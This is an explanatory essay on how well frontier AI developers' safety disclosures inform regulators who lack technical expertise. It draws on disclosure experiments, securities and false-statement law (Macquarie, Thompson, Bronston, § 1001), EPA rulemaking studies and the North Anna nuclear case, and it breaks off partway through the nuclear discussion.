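# How adequate are AI safety disclosures to regulators without technical depth?

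## What a safety disclosure is and why the reader's expertise matters

A safety disclosure is information that a developer gives a public authority about a system's risks, tests, safeguards or incidents. Aircraft makers, drug companies and nuclear plant operators have made such disclosures for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, began making them in the 2020s, at first under voluntary promises to governments and now partly under law.

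The official who reads a developer's safety disclosure usually did not build the system or run the tests, and may lack the training to tell a strong test from a weak one. So a disclosure can be accurate and still leave its reader with a mistaken view of the danger. A workable definition is that a disclosure is adequate if the authority can use it to reach a correct view of the risk it must decide on. Adequacy then depends on the reader, and the same forty pages might serve a team of machine-learning researchers well and a general-purpose ministry badly. A developer could fairly object that it does not choose the ministry's staff, but it does choose what to disclose and knows better than anyone what it left out.

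### What developers send and what authorities decide

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the fuller lists of what a developer could report. Developers would share the results of safety evaluations done before and after release, with the underlying code and data. These evaluations include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Developers would also share risk assessments, with any evidence of dangerous capabilities such as skill at cyberattacks or deception. They would describe their safeguards, from training methods and monitoring to customer screening, and disclose where these failed or were not adopted. Incident reports would cover near misses as well as deaths, injuries and damage to infrastructure. Three of the paper's ten authors worked at Google DeepMind or did the work there, so the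 list comes partly from people with experience inside a developer.

Legal duties are narrower. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in September 2026 that no US federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days if it judges the incident material to investors, and California has a reporting law for large developers. A company that sees something alarming in a test may still have no clear duty to make it public.

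An authority reads these documents to decide whether to act, and often it decides not to. If it does act, it may send a request for information (a formal demand for documents or answers), run its own tests, or require a new safeguard. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models in the EU, can even order a model off the market, as Christoph explained in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Lawyers call information material when it could influence such a decision. It is hard to judge from the outside which details of an AI test are material, and an official who does not understand how the test works will not notice that a missing detail would have changed her mind.

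### Why the reader often cannot check

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) explains why disclosure has a reputation as cheap regulation and why it is hard to do well. An agency that requires disclosure does not have to write detailed technical standards. It can tell companies to hand over whatever is "relevant" or "material" and leave them to bear the cost of collecting it. But to get anything useful, the agency has to know what to ask for, which is difficult without AI expertise or some prior view into the systems. Companies may resist on grounds of trade secrecy, and verifying their answers takes auditors or insiders willing to speak. The paper deals mainly with disclosure to the public and treats reports to government as registration, but the agency faces the same difficulties in both.

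Their main example is a 2020 executive order that told US federal agencies to publish inventories of their own AI uses. An earlier inventory had taken some thirty Stanford students more than a year. At most half of the agencies with demonstrable AI uses published anything, and Customs and Border Protection added its facial recognition system only after academics pointed out that it was missing. These agencies had no product to sell, so a regulator dealing with a company that has a launch date starts from a worse position.

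Specialists are scarce, too. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that in June 2026 the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds. Christoph called the unit that oversees the riskiest models small for its task, and the pool of qualified outside evaluators even smaller. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave some of the reasons in autumn 2025. The office advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical workers at the top AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Hiring took months, and only EU citizens could apply. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had no equivalent law to enforce but had more flexible pay and fewer limits on nationality, employed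 about 90 technical staff by August 2025.

Skilled staff also need something to examine. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company limited it to selected partners. *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, in The Decoder, reported that EU regulators still had no access a month later, although the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic, and that the British institute was the only authority to have tested the model directly. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked. The Commission welcomed the offer but had not decided which of its bodies would use the model. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had ever requested Mythos, its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question.

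The Commission's official position, LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, was that it would secure access "if needed" once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Until then it depended on goodwill. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not yielded access, and that her office's analysis had found significant capabilities in the model. Without the model, the office presumably based that analysis on what Anthropic and outside testers had reported. The analysis may well have been right, but the office could not verify it independently.

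The bargaining continued after the new powers took effect. Anthropic had told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share the model, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*, and in late May it proposed access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Months of argument over the scope of that access followed. By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but would not get the newer Mythos 5.1, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

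An authority can get some of the expertise it lacks from outsiders. Kolt and colleagues list technical competence among the qualities that a government recipient of safety information needs, and they propose that specialists from universities and civil society read the information and advise officials. An independent reviewer, meaning an outside body that reads a developer's evidence and reports on it to others, can make up for an authority's lack of expertise but still depends on the developer for access.

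### How a true document can mislead

The simplest failure is a false statement, such as a company writing that its model failed a test of dangerous capabilities when the model passed. Harder cases involve statements that are literally true but can still mislead. Courts have spent some ninety years judging what companies tell investors under American securities law, which provides useful terms for these cases.

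The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) is the clearest recent source for the distinction between half-truths and pure omissions. The Court uses "half-truth" for a true statement that misleads because the speaker leaves out something the listener needs to understand it. A pure omission is saying nothing at all about a matter. In Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, and makes a pure omission if he tells them nothing.

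The lawsuit concerned a company that stored heavy fuel oil and whose offering documents did not discuss a coming international cap on sulphur in ships' fuel. When the company later announced a drop in contracted storage, its share price fell 41%. The Court held unanimously that the antifraud rule the investors invoked covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Silence is unlawful only where some other provision creates a duty to speak. Some regulated fields have such a duty, called a duty of candour, which requires the company to volunteer relevant information to the authority.

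Opaque documentation is a different problem because it contains the important fact, but in a form the reader is unlikely to find or understand. *Buried facts doctrine in securities regulation* (Inquirer Business) describes a company that had sued its former president and others over a $936,000 loss on its tobacco inventory. Shareholders learned of the suit on page 20 of the proxy statement, the document companies send out before a vote. The link to the tobacco loss was on page 10, and the amount appeared only in an accompanying forty-page financial statement. A court found the proxy statement materially defective, although a patient shareholder could have pieced together all the facts.

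Courts do not always require companies to make material facts easy to find. In *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (2020), the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger concluded from a group of Delaware cases that disclosing a material fact in a footnote or an exhibit can be sufficient, and that whether the fact counts as "buried" may depend on its significance. A federal appeals court took a broader view of what readers are owed in a 1990 ruling, which the legal database vLex carries as *McMahan & Co. v. Wherehouse*. It judged disclosure by its ability to inform buyers accurately rather than by its literal truth.

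These rules work less well for AI regulators. Judges assume the reader is a reasonable investor, and investors have help. As Guha and colleagues point out, securities analysts turn technical filings into signals ordinary people can follow, such as share prices, and well-funded shareholders sue over omissions. An official with a confidential report on a model's biological capabilities has no analysts or share price to rely on.

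### Four demands on a disclosure

A safety disclosure should meet four separate standards. It should be accurate, meaning its statements are true, and complete, meaning the developer has left out nothing material. It should also be understandable to the people who must act on it, and checkable, meaning someone other than the developer can determine whether it is accurate and complete.

Falsehoods make a disclosure inaccurate, half-truths and pure omissions make it incomplete, and opaque documentation makes it hard to understand. A disclosure can avoid all of these faults and still be impossible to check, in which case the regulator is relying on trust. Guha and colleagues offer food labels as a warning. The labels are detailed and easy to read, but American regulators stopped randomly sampling the food itself, and congressional auditors concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000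 labels would depend largely on the food industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, draws a similar lesson for AI. Under the motto "trust but verify", it favours robust ways to verify companies' safety claims independently.

Guha and colleagues find a slightly different list in the research literature on disclosure. It includes understandability, verifiability and actionability, which means that the recipient can do something with the information. Whether a regulator can act depends mostly on its legal powers, so it is better to treat actionability as a fact about the regulator than as a quality of the document.

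The demands conflict, because every addition for the sake of completeness lengthens the document, and jargon and excess detail overwhelm readers. There is also information that no developer can supply. Guha and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably forecast the impact of a new system, and experts disagree on how to measure whether anyone has explained a model's behaviour. A company is not hiding anything when it fails to report what nobody knows, but it should tell the authority that the information is unknown.

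### An invented example: 18 tasks out of 100

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model that can solve 20% or more of a certain class of dangerous tasks. It tests a new model on 100 such tasks and reports to the authority that the model solved 18, which is below the threshold.

That is true, but a test of 100 tasks measures the model's underlying success rate only loosely. The 95% interval, roughly the range of rates that fit the result, runs from about 12% to 27%. The developer ran this test without giving the model tools, so it could not search the web or run code. The developer did not report another run, in which the model had tools and scored 31%.

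A lay official sees that eighteen is less than twenty and concludes that the developer has kept its promise and she can close the file. Most people would reason the same way from the same sentence.

An expert would start by calculating how much the score could vary by chance, assuming the 100 tasks are a random draw from all tasks of the kind. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would score 18 or lower in more than a third of such tests, and a model with a true rate of 25% would still score below 20 about one time in ten. With an observed rate of 18%, the developer would need around 1,500 tasks to bring the whole confidence interval below the threshold. The test therefore doesn't establish that the model's true rate is below 20%, though it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

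| What the expert asks | Answer in the invented case | Can she get it from the report alone? |
|---|---|---|
| How precisely does the test measure the success rate? | 95% interval of about 12% to 27% | Yes, by calculation |
| Could the model use tools, and will customers' versions have them? | It had none in the reported test | No |
| Did you run the test in any other way? | Yes, with tools, and it scored 31% | No |
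| Can we run it ourselves? | Only with access to the model | No |

The interval is a problem of understanding, since anyone with the right training can work it out from 18 and 100, but even a trained reader can't recover the 31% because the report leaves out that run. If that run also used 100 tasks, its interval is about 23% to 41%, entirely above the threshold. Because the developer chose to discuss this capability, leaving the run out makes the report a half-truth rather than a pure omission. If the developer had put the figure in an unlabelled row of a long spreadsheet, the fault would be opaque documentation.

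The developer may have had a good reason to exclude the second run. Perhaps the model found the answers online, so the score measured searching more than skill. The authority could weigh that explanation if the developer had disclosed it. But the official will learn of the run only if she asks about tools, and she will ask only if she knows that tools can change the score. Even then, she has to trust the developer's answer unless she can get access to the model and repeat the test.

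## Laboratory experiments on complex disclosure

The official in that example had to ask about tools before she could learn of the missing run. An argument in economics implies that she shouldn't have to. If developers with good results always publish them, she can take silence as a sign of bad results, so a developer gains nothing by keeping quiet. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Economists call this unravelling, because each disclosure puts pressure on those still silent.

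### The unravelling argument

Suppose ten developers each have one model, and there is one model at each safety level from 1 (the worst) to 10. Each developer knows its model's level, can prove it without expense or effort, and wants the official to estimate that level as high as possible. It may stay silent but may not lie. The official knows all this except which developer has which level, and she wants her estimate to be right.

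If all ten stay silent, her best estimate for each is the average, 5.5. Every developer above 5.5 would do better by proving its level, and once those five do, her estimate for the remaining developers falls.

| Levels still silent | Official's estimate of a silent developer | Who now gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
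| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

The developer at level 2 would prefer to stay silent, but it discloses because the official would otherwise rate it below its true level. That leaves only the worst developer silent, so the official can infer its level. This happens without any law requiring disclosure.

According to Montero and Sheth's *Naivety about hidden information* (2019), the prediction holds only if firms can back up what they disclose, disclosure costs them almost nothing, and readers are extremely sceptical of any silence.

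The argument is weakest in its assumption that officials are sceptical. Suppose four in ten officials are naive, meaning that they infer nothing from silence and assume a level of 5.5, and that a developer can't tell in advance which kind of official it will get. Unravelling then stops early, with the developers at levels 1, 2 and 3 still silent. Sceptical officials correctly estimate the average level of these three as 2, naive officials assume 5.5, and the average estimate across all officials is 3.4. The developer at level 3 therefore does better by staying silent, while the developer at level 4 does better by disclosing. If every official were naive, the developers at the bottom five levels would all stay silent.

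A legislator might respond by requiring every developer to report its level truthfully. The developer can still choose between a plain report and one so complicated that some officials can't decode it. A sceptical official who can't decode it is still fairly safe from being misled, because she can reason that a developer with good news would have written plainly, and treat the complicated report as she would have treated silence. A naive official who can't decode it goes back to assuming the level is 5.5.

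Adding expert readers would reduce the gain from writing a complicated report, but would not by itself stop developers from writing one. Suppose half of all officials can decode any report, and the rest are sceptical and naive in the same proportions as before. If the developer at level 1 writes plainly, every official rates it 1. If it writes a complicated report, half of the officials still rate it 1 and the others rate it 3.4 on average, for an overall average of 2.2. Its gain is half what it would be without the experts. The same three developers still prefer the complicated report, because an official who decodes it rates them no lower than she would have rated a plain one. To change their choice, the authority would have to penalise needless complexity, for instance by sending the report back and delaying its decision.

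### What happened when people played the game

The unravelling argument assumes that people reason carefully, but real people may reason differently. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in an experiment. A sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what she had or had not seen. Senders also stated their beliefs about how receivers would act, and receivers stated theirs about the information.

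Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much a sender withheld depended strongly on how she expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted in line with their own beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. A VoxEU column about the experiment concluded that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

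Receivers were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback". This condition matters for regulators because it suggests that people can learn to be suspicious if they keep finding out what a silent sender was hiding.

Mandatory disclosure forbids silence, at least on paper. The same three economists therefore ran a second experiment, *Complex Disclosure*, published in *Management Science*, in which senders had to report their private information truthfully but could choose how complex to make the report. For example, a sender whose information is the number 4 could show either 4 or a needlessly complex set of numbers that add up to it, such as 7, −5, 9, −3, −6 and 2. Both reports are complete and true, and anyone with enough time and care can get the right answer from either.

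Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and they benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing them. If the mistakes had been random, with guesses too high as often as too low, a sender who wanted a high guess would have gained little on average. Complexity helps the sender when the errors tend to be in the sender's favour, as when a confused reader makes a middling guess about something bad.

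The economists looked for the cause using statistical analysis, including a model of how receivers form their judgements, and found two possible explanations. Receivers may have been naive about strategy, failing to ask why a sender with a simple fact had written a complicated report. Or they may have been overconfident, believing they had worked out the answer when they hadn't.

An authority would want to know whether its officials are naive or overconfident. A warning that developers sometimes complicate bad news on purpose might help a naive official, but it would do little for an overconfident one, who thinks she has already seen through the complication. She needs a way to discover her errors, such as a second reader who works out the answer separately, or a reply to the developer stating how she understood the report.

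The complex reports in the second experiment were accurate, complete, and checkable by anyone who did the work. They failed only one of the four standards for a safety disclosure, being understandable, and that was enough for senders to profit.

### Agencies with too much to read

Each report in these experiments describes a single fact. Real agencies receive large amounts of material from many parties over several years, and most of the senders would deny hiding anything.

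The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that American regulators receive too much information. In Wagner (2010), *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, "filter failure" means the failure of Congress and the courts to require any filtering of the information that flows through the regulatory system. Participants have more incentive to send too much than too little. Filter failure can lead to "information capture", in which participants gain influence over an agency by sending it more material than it or anyone else can process. Wagner's 2011 version of the article adds that courts developed several of the doctrines responsible in order to keep official decisions in the open, but that these doctrines accidentally reward participants for overwhelming the agency.

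The incentive is easiest to see in the way US agencies write rules. An agency publishes a proposal, anyone may comment, and the agency then issues a final rule that the losers can challenge in court. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, explain that a party that files no detailed comment during this period gives up its right to appeal later. Any detailed, well-supported comment could lead to a lawsuit, and the agency is most vulnerable on technical facts. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to include everything they can. Unlike the senders in the experiment, they may have no wish to confuse the agency, but its officials have just as much to read.

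Wagner and her two co-authors then measured who communicated with the agency. They studied 90 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic air pollution from industries as different as boat building and coke ovens. For each industry, EPA had to find out which plants polluted least, because limits for existing plants had to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%. The companies that EPA was about to regulate held much of the information on how the plants worked, so the agency depended on them before it could write the first draft of a rule.

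Law students went through the index of each rule's official file and recorded the type, date and affiliation of every contact with an outside group. On average, EPA had 178 such contacts per rule before it published a proposal, or about 16,000 for the whole set, including contacts with state governments. More than half were informal and did not answer any information request. These informal contacts alone were more than double the number of formal comments that followed. Wagner and colleagues found that the regulated industries participated much more than other groups and had much more influence.

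To measure influence, the students also coded whether each change that EPA described when it issued a final rule weakened or strengthened the rule. EPA seldom named the industry commenters behind a change, so the study assumed that industry had asked for the weakening changes and public interest groups for the strengthening ones. The assumption is crude, but it has some support because rules that drew more industry comments also had more weakening changes.

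The imbalance at EPA is more likely to come from the process than from weak or friendly officials. EPA was chosen for the study partly because it had a reputation for resisting bribes, gifts, cosy relationships and the lure of industry jobs. Highly technical rules are expensive to understand, and public interest groups can afford to work on only a few of them. Companies that have spent years discussing a draft with the agency also know the reasoning behind it, which outsiders have to reconstruct.

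Courts corrected little of this. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that courts reviewed only 8% of the same 90 rules, or about seven.

The air-toxics study only partly supports the laboratory result. It counts contacts and changes, and neither count shows whether an EPA engineer ever misunderstood a document. Some of the weakening changes may have corrected real mistakes, since companies know their own plants. The coding also gave trivial changes the same weight as serious ones. EPA had no duty to log contacts before the proposal, so the true number was probably higher. The study does establish that an agency with technical staff can hear mostly from one side, through channels that outsiders can't easily follow. Confidential reports on AI models could be worse, because there may be no other side for the regulator to hear from.

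### Regulators are not laboratory receivers

An official has options that the receiver in a simple game lacks, most obviously asking questions. If the developer in the ten-level example must tell the truth, the official can ask for the level as a single figure and no longer needs to interpret the complicated report. But a real model has no single safety level, so the official has to know which figure to request. The developer of the invented model that solved 18 tasks out of 100 could have answered a vague question with another true but useless document.

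Repeated dealings should help too. A developer that will return next year with another model has a reputation to protect, and the silence experiment suggests that receivers grow more sceptical with feedback. But dealing with the same company again doesn't guarantee feedback. In a game, the organisers can reveal the hidden number after each round, whereas an official who approves a risky model may see nothing go wrong for years and reasonably but wrongly conclude that she judged the report well. The nearest substitutes are incident reports and later testing by outsiders. An authority that wants its staff to become better readers of disclosures would benefit from comparing these with what the developer first told it.

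The sceptical official's hardest problem is that honest developers also write complicated reports. In *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, Aghamolla and Smith (2023) studied company managers' disclosures to investors and found that managers sometimes use complexity to obscure and sometimes to inform. Complexity did not simply rise as a firm's performance got worse. A reader who marked down every complicated document would penalise some companies that were trying to tell her more.

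This weakens the unravelling argument even if every official is fully sceptical. Suppose there are two developers at each of the ten levels, and one of each pair has a system that nobody could describe simply. Those ten developers have to send complicated reports, while the other ten can choose. Officials can't decode a complicated report or tell whether the complexity was necessary. The developers at levels 1 to 4 who have a choice will therefore still choose complexity. The official then faces fourteen complicated reports with an average level of about 4.6, so even a developer at level 4 looks better by sending a complicated report than by disclosing its level simply.

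The official's estimate of 4.6 is correct on average but wrong for nearly every developer in the group. Even the best developer, at level 10, is rated 4.6. That developer has as much reason as the official to want a standard format that requires everyone to state the main results plainly, followed by the complicated material for readers who can use it.

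## Thompson v. United States: true statements that mislead

*Complex Disclosure* forbade senders to lie, but they still profited by making true reports hard to read. Similarly, some American criminal laws punish people for telling an authority something false, but not for misleading it with true statements. The clearest recent example is *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a Supreme Court case about a Chicago politician and three bank loans.

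### Three loans and two phone calls

Patrick Thompson borrowed $110,000 from the Washington Federal Bank for Savings in 2011 to pay for his stake in a law firm. He borrowed another $20,000 in 2013 and $89,000 in 2014, for a total of $219,000. The bank failed in 2017. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and winds up failed banks, became responsible for collecting its loans. In February 2018, the company that handled the loans for the FDIC billed Thompson $269,120.58, the $219,000 plus interest.

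Thompson called the company's customer service line, which recorded the call. He told the agent that he had "no idea where the 269 number comes from" and that he thought he had borrowed $110,000. Six days later two FDIC contractors called him, and according to their notes he mentioned borrowing $110,000 for home improvement. According to the Federalist Society's summary of the case, the contractors soon learned of the other two loans and called him again on 5 March, and he still expressed doubt about the higher balance. He and the FDIC eventually settled the debt for $219,000.

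Prosecutors charged Thompson under 18 U.S.C. § 1014, which makes it a crime to knowingly make "any false statement or report" to influence the FDIC's action on a loan. A jury convicted him on two counts, one for each of the first two calls. Thompson argued that his words were literally true because he had borrowed $110,000 and then borrowed more. According to *Heir to Chicago political dynasty brings his false statement charges to Supreme Court* (Howe, 2025), part of his defence was that he had told the FDIC what he borrowed, not what he owed. He didn't defend the remark about home improvement.

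The trial judge and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Chicago, saw no need to decide whether Thompson's statements were true, because under Seventh Circuit precedent a misleading statement was enough. The Sixth Circuit had ruled in 2013 that the same law did not cover statements that were misleading but true.

### Why "false" does not include "misleading"

The Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the Sixth Circuit. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that "false" means "not true", and that some misleading statements are true. A surgeon who tells a patient that he has done a hundred of these operations, but not that 99 of the patients died, has misled the patient without saying anything false. Many other federal laws mention misleading statements as well as false ones, so Congress could have added "misleading" to § 1014.

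The result is lopsided because the Court had already held in 1997 that § 1014 doesn't require a false statement to be material. Telling the FDIC a small lie about a loan can therefore be a crime under § 1014, while telling it a half-truth that hides half of the debt is not.

The ruling did not clear Thompson, because the lower courts had never decided whether his statements were false. The Court agreed with both sides that context matters in deciding that. Thompson conceded that "I borrowed $110,000" would have been a false answer to "did you borrow $269,000?"

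Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the ruling, gave the example of a mother who finds an empty plate and asks her daughter whether she ate all the cookies. The girl, who ate twelve, says "I ate three". Alito considered that false, because in context she is saying that she ate only three. Her answer closely resembles the half-truth in Justice Sotomayor's cake example, but the girl was answering a direct question.

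The Court sent the case back to the Seventh Circuit to decide whether a reasonable jury could have found Thompson's statements false. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought that court had little left to do except uphold the verdict, because the trial judge had correctly told the jury that it could convict only for false statements. SCOTUSblog also noted that the conviction might survive. By then, Thompson had served his four months in prison.

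### Bronston and the questioner's job

Lawyers call Thompson's argument the literal-truth defence. Its best-known source is *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a case about perjury, or lying under oath. During his company's bankruptcy proceedings, a creditor's lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston under oath whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any. Bronston answered that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. The lawyer went on to another question.

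The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Bronston's conviction. The perjury law punished witnesses for stating what they did not believe, and the Court refused to extend it to what an answer implied. Honest witnesses also give answers that miss the question, because they are nervous or have misunderstood it, so the Court made it the lawyer's job to notice an evasive answer and press for a proper one.

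The Supreme Court recognised a limit in Bronston. The trial judge had compared Bronston to a man who says he entered a store five times that day when he knows it was fifty. The Court thought this was different, because "five times" answers the question and gives the questioner no sign that anything is missing. Bronston's answer did give a sign, because the lawyer had asked about Bronston himself and he answered about his company.

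### When the official cannot see the evasion

Technical evasions are often harder to spot than Bronston's, which a careful reader of the transcript can catch without knowing anything about Swiss banking. Suppose the official with the invented 18-in-100 report asks whether the developer tested the model with tools, and the developer replies that its standard test doesn't use them. She could notice that the developer hasn't answered her question. But if she doesn't know that tools matter, she will ask something like "how did the model do on the dangerous tasks?" The reply that it solved 18 out of 100 answers that question, and she has no reason to ask another.

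That reply resembles "five times" more than it resembles Bronston's answer, so a prosecutor could argue that the literal-truth defence doesn't cover it. The argument might fail, because the man at the store understated a single total, whereas the developer ran two tests and reported one accurately. If the developer had filed the report without being asked anything, the prosecutor would have even less context to rely on.

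The FDIC was also much better placed than the official to catch a misleading statement. It was collecting the loans and had already put the right balance on its invoice, so Thompson's half-truth was unlikely to fool it for long. The official can't check the developer's figure in this way, because the only record of the 31% run is in the developer's files.

There are still good reasons to keep the defence in criminal law. People can check their own words against the facts, but they can't be sure what a listener, or later a jury, will take those words to imply. The maximum sentence under § 1014 is 30 years. According to Law360's *Patrick D. Thompson, Petitioner v. United States*, Thompson argued that a broad reading could expose borrowers to unintended criminal liability, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers argued that it would infringe constitutional rights.

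AI developers could raise a similar objection. Any readable summary of a model's tests leaves out some runs, perhaps because they crashed or used an early version of the model. If an engineer could go to prison because a jury later decided that an omitted run was important, her lawyers would tell her to send the authority everything. The authority would then face the overload that Wagner described, so a rule against half-truths would encourage opaque documentation.

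These are reasons for caution about sending people to prison, but they don't oblige a regulator to accept a misleading report. Where its powers allow, the regulator can return the report, demand a correction or delay an approval without proving that anyone lied.

The regulator can also ask questions that make the defence harder to use. Even an official who knows nothing about tools can tell the developer to list every run of the test, with the conditions and score for each. If the developer then lists only the run that scored 18, the list is false. The official can also ask the developer to state its conclusion as well as its evidence. A developer with a 31% result in its files can truthfully say "the model solved 18 of 100 tasks", but it would have trouble defending a claim about the model's ability, such as "the model cannot solve 20% of such tasks". The developer may still argue that a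 run with tools was a different test. The official could reduce that risk by asking for every test of the capability, under any conditions.

### Laws that reach further

The literal-truth defence is much weaker where a law covers misleading statements. The Supreme Court listed several such laws, including one on the labelling of consumer products. California's frontier AI law bans misleading statements, and the EU's AI Act penalises both misleading and incomplete information. Under such laws, the developer of the 18-in-100 model could not defend its report just by showing that every sentence was true. The dispute would instead be about whether the missing run was material and, depending on the law, what the developer knew or intended.

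The main criminal law for reports to US federal agencies is 18 U.S.C. § 1001. One part punishes materially false statements, and several appeals courts have accepted literal truth as a defence to that charge. Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements from False Statement Liability* says the Thompson ruling could affect cases under similar criminal statutes. But another part of § 1001 punishes anyone who conceals a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device", and a true statement is no defence there.

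The Seventh Circuit applied the concealment clause in December 2025, less than nine months after the Thompson ruling. The defendant, a Homeland Security agent, had taken money from a drug dealer to protect him from investigation. He had left information about the dealer off his agency's forms, including the dealer's part in an unauthorised drug deal. Judge Kolar (2025), in *United States v. Anthony Sabaini*, upheld the conviction and explained in a footnote that Thompson was not relevant, because § 1001 covers concealment as well as false statements. To prove concealment, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly and willfully hid a material fact that he had a duty to disclose.

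The materiality test helps an authority that lacks expertise. As Kolar explained, a fact can be material even if it did not influence the agency's decision. The agent's supervisors testified that they would have considered the drug deal when deciding whether to use the dealer as an informant, and that was enough. A developer would therefore gain little by arguing that the official wouldn't have understood the 31% result.

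A duty to disclose is harder to prove. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), an official had asked his agency's ethics office about a golf trip with a lobbyist without mentioning that the lobbyist was seeking his help with property the agency controlled. The federal appeals court in Washington overturned his convictions for concealment and rejected the argument that a person who begins talking to the government must disclose everything relevant. Under that reasoning, a developer that reports one test doesn't automatically have to report the others. Prosecutors would need another source for the duty, such as a regulation that requires developers to submit all their results.

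Securities law takes a different approach to people who have begun to speak. The antifraud rule in *Macquarie v. Moab*, the fuel-storage case, requires companies to add only the facts needed to keep their existing statements from misleading, so it does not cover pure omissions. The Supreme Court contrasted it with section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the documents companies file when they offer shares to the public and also makes companies liable for leaving out facts they were "required" to state. The decision limited what investors could sue over but left the Securities and Exchange Commission free to enforce its own disclosure rules.

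Suppose the developer of the 18-in-100 model sends its report to a US federal agency. The table compares the report as written with two other versions, one that doesn't mention the capability and one that includes the 31% in an unlabelled row of a long spreadsheet. The middle row is based on a hypothetical law that applies the *Macquarie* distinction to reports to regulators, since the actual rule protects investors.

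| Type of law | Reports 18, omits the 31% | Does not mention the capability | Buries the 31% in a spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers only false statements, like § 1014 | Probably no violation, unless the context makes the statement false | No violation | Probably no violation |
| Also covers half-truths, like the rule in *Macquarie* | Violation if the missing run is material and the developer had the required intent | No violation | Depends on whether the report as a whole misleads |
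| Concealment clause of § 1001 | Violation if the developer had a duty to report the run and deliberately hid it | Violation on the same conditions | Hard to prove, because the developer handed over the figure |

A ban on half-truths could thus encourage a cautious developer to say nothing about a capability, because describing only some of its tests risks leaving out something material, and silence is legal unless another law requires disclosure. An authority that wants to know about the capability needs a rule that makes the developer report it.

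## The North Anna nuclear plant and the duty to volunteer information

American nuclear regulators have required companies to volunteer safety information since 1976, when they ruled in a case about a fault under a power station in rural Virginia. The Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) wanted to build four reactors at the site, called North Anna. The Atomic Energy Commission, whose licensing work passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975, had to judge whether the ground was safe to build on. A fault is a break in the rock along which the two sides have moved, and they can move again if the fault is still active.

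### What VEPCO knew and what it told the regulator

In February 1970 a local geology professor, John Funkhouser, told VEPCO's engineer at the site that he saw signs of serious faulting. The engineer did not appreciate what this meant and did not tell his superiors, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975). On 30 April 1973, about a week after starting its own study of the fault, VEPCO issued a safety report stating that faulting at the site was "neither known nor is it suspected".

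The fault turned out to run through the excavations for all four reactors. In August 1973 a citizens' group, the North Anna Environmental Coalition, asked the regulator to reopen the licensing proceedings. It later alleged 24 false statements, which the parties narrowed to 19. A licensing board found in 1975 that 12 of them were false and material and fined VEPCO $60,000. The NRC's commissioners reduced this to seven statements and $32,500 in 1976, and the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld their decision in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978).

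By then the regulators had concluded that the fault was inactive. Another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, agreed in *North Anna Envtl. Coalition v. NRC* (1976) that the fault required no change to the plant's design. VEPCO could therefore say that it had failed to report something harmless. Environmental Law Reporter argued that this did not excuse the company, because the regulator needs to hear about a possible danger early enough to judge it independently, whatever it eventually decides.

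### Three rulings on one phrase

The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC revoke a licence for "any material false statement" in the application. VEPCO argued that it had been honest, and all sides accepted that it had believed its statements when it made them. The NRC ruled against VEPCO on each of the terms "material", "false" and "statement".

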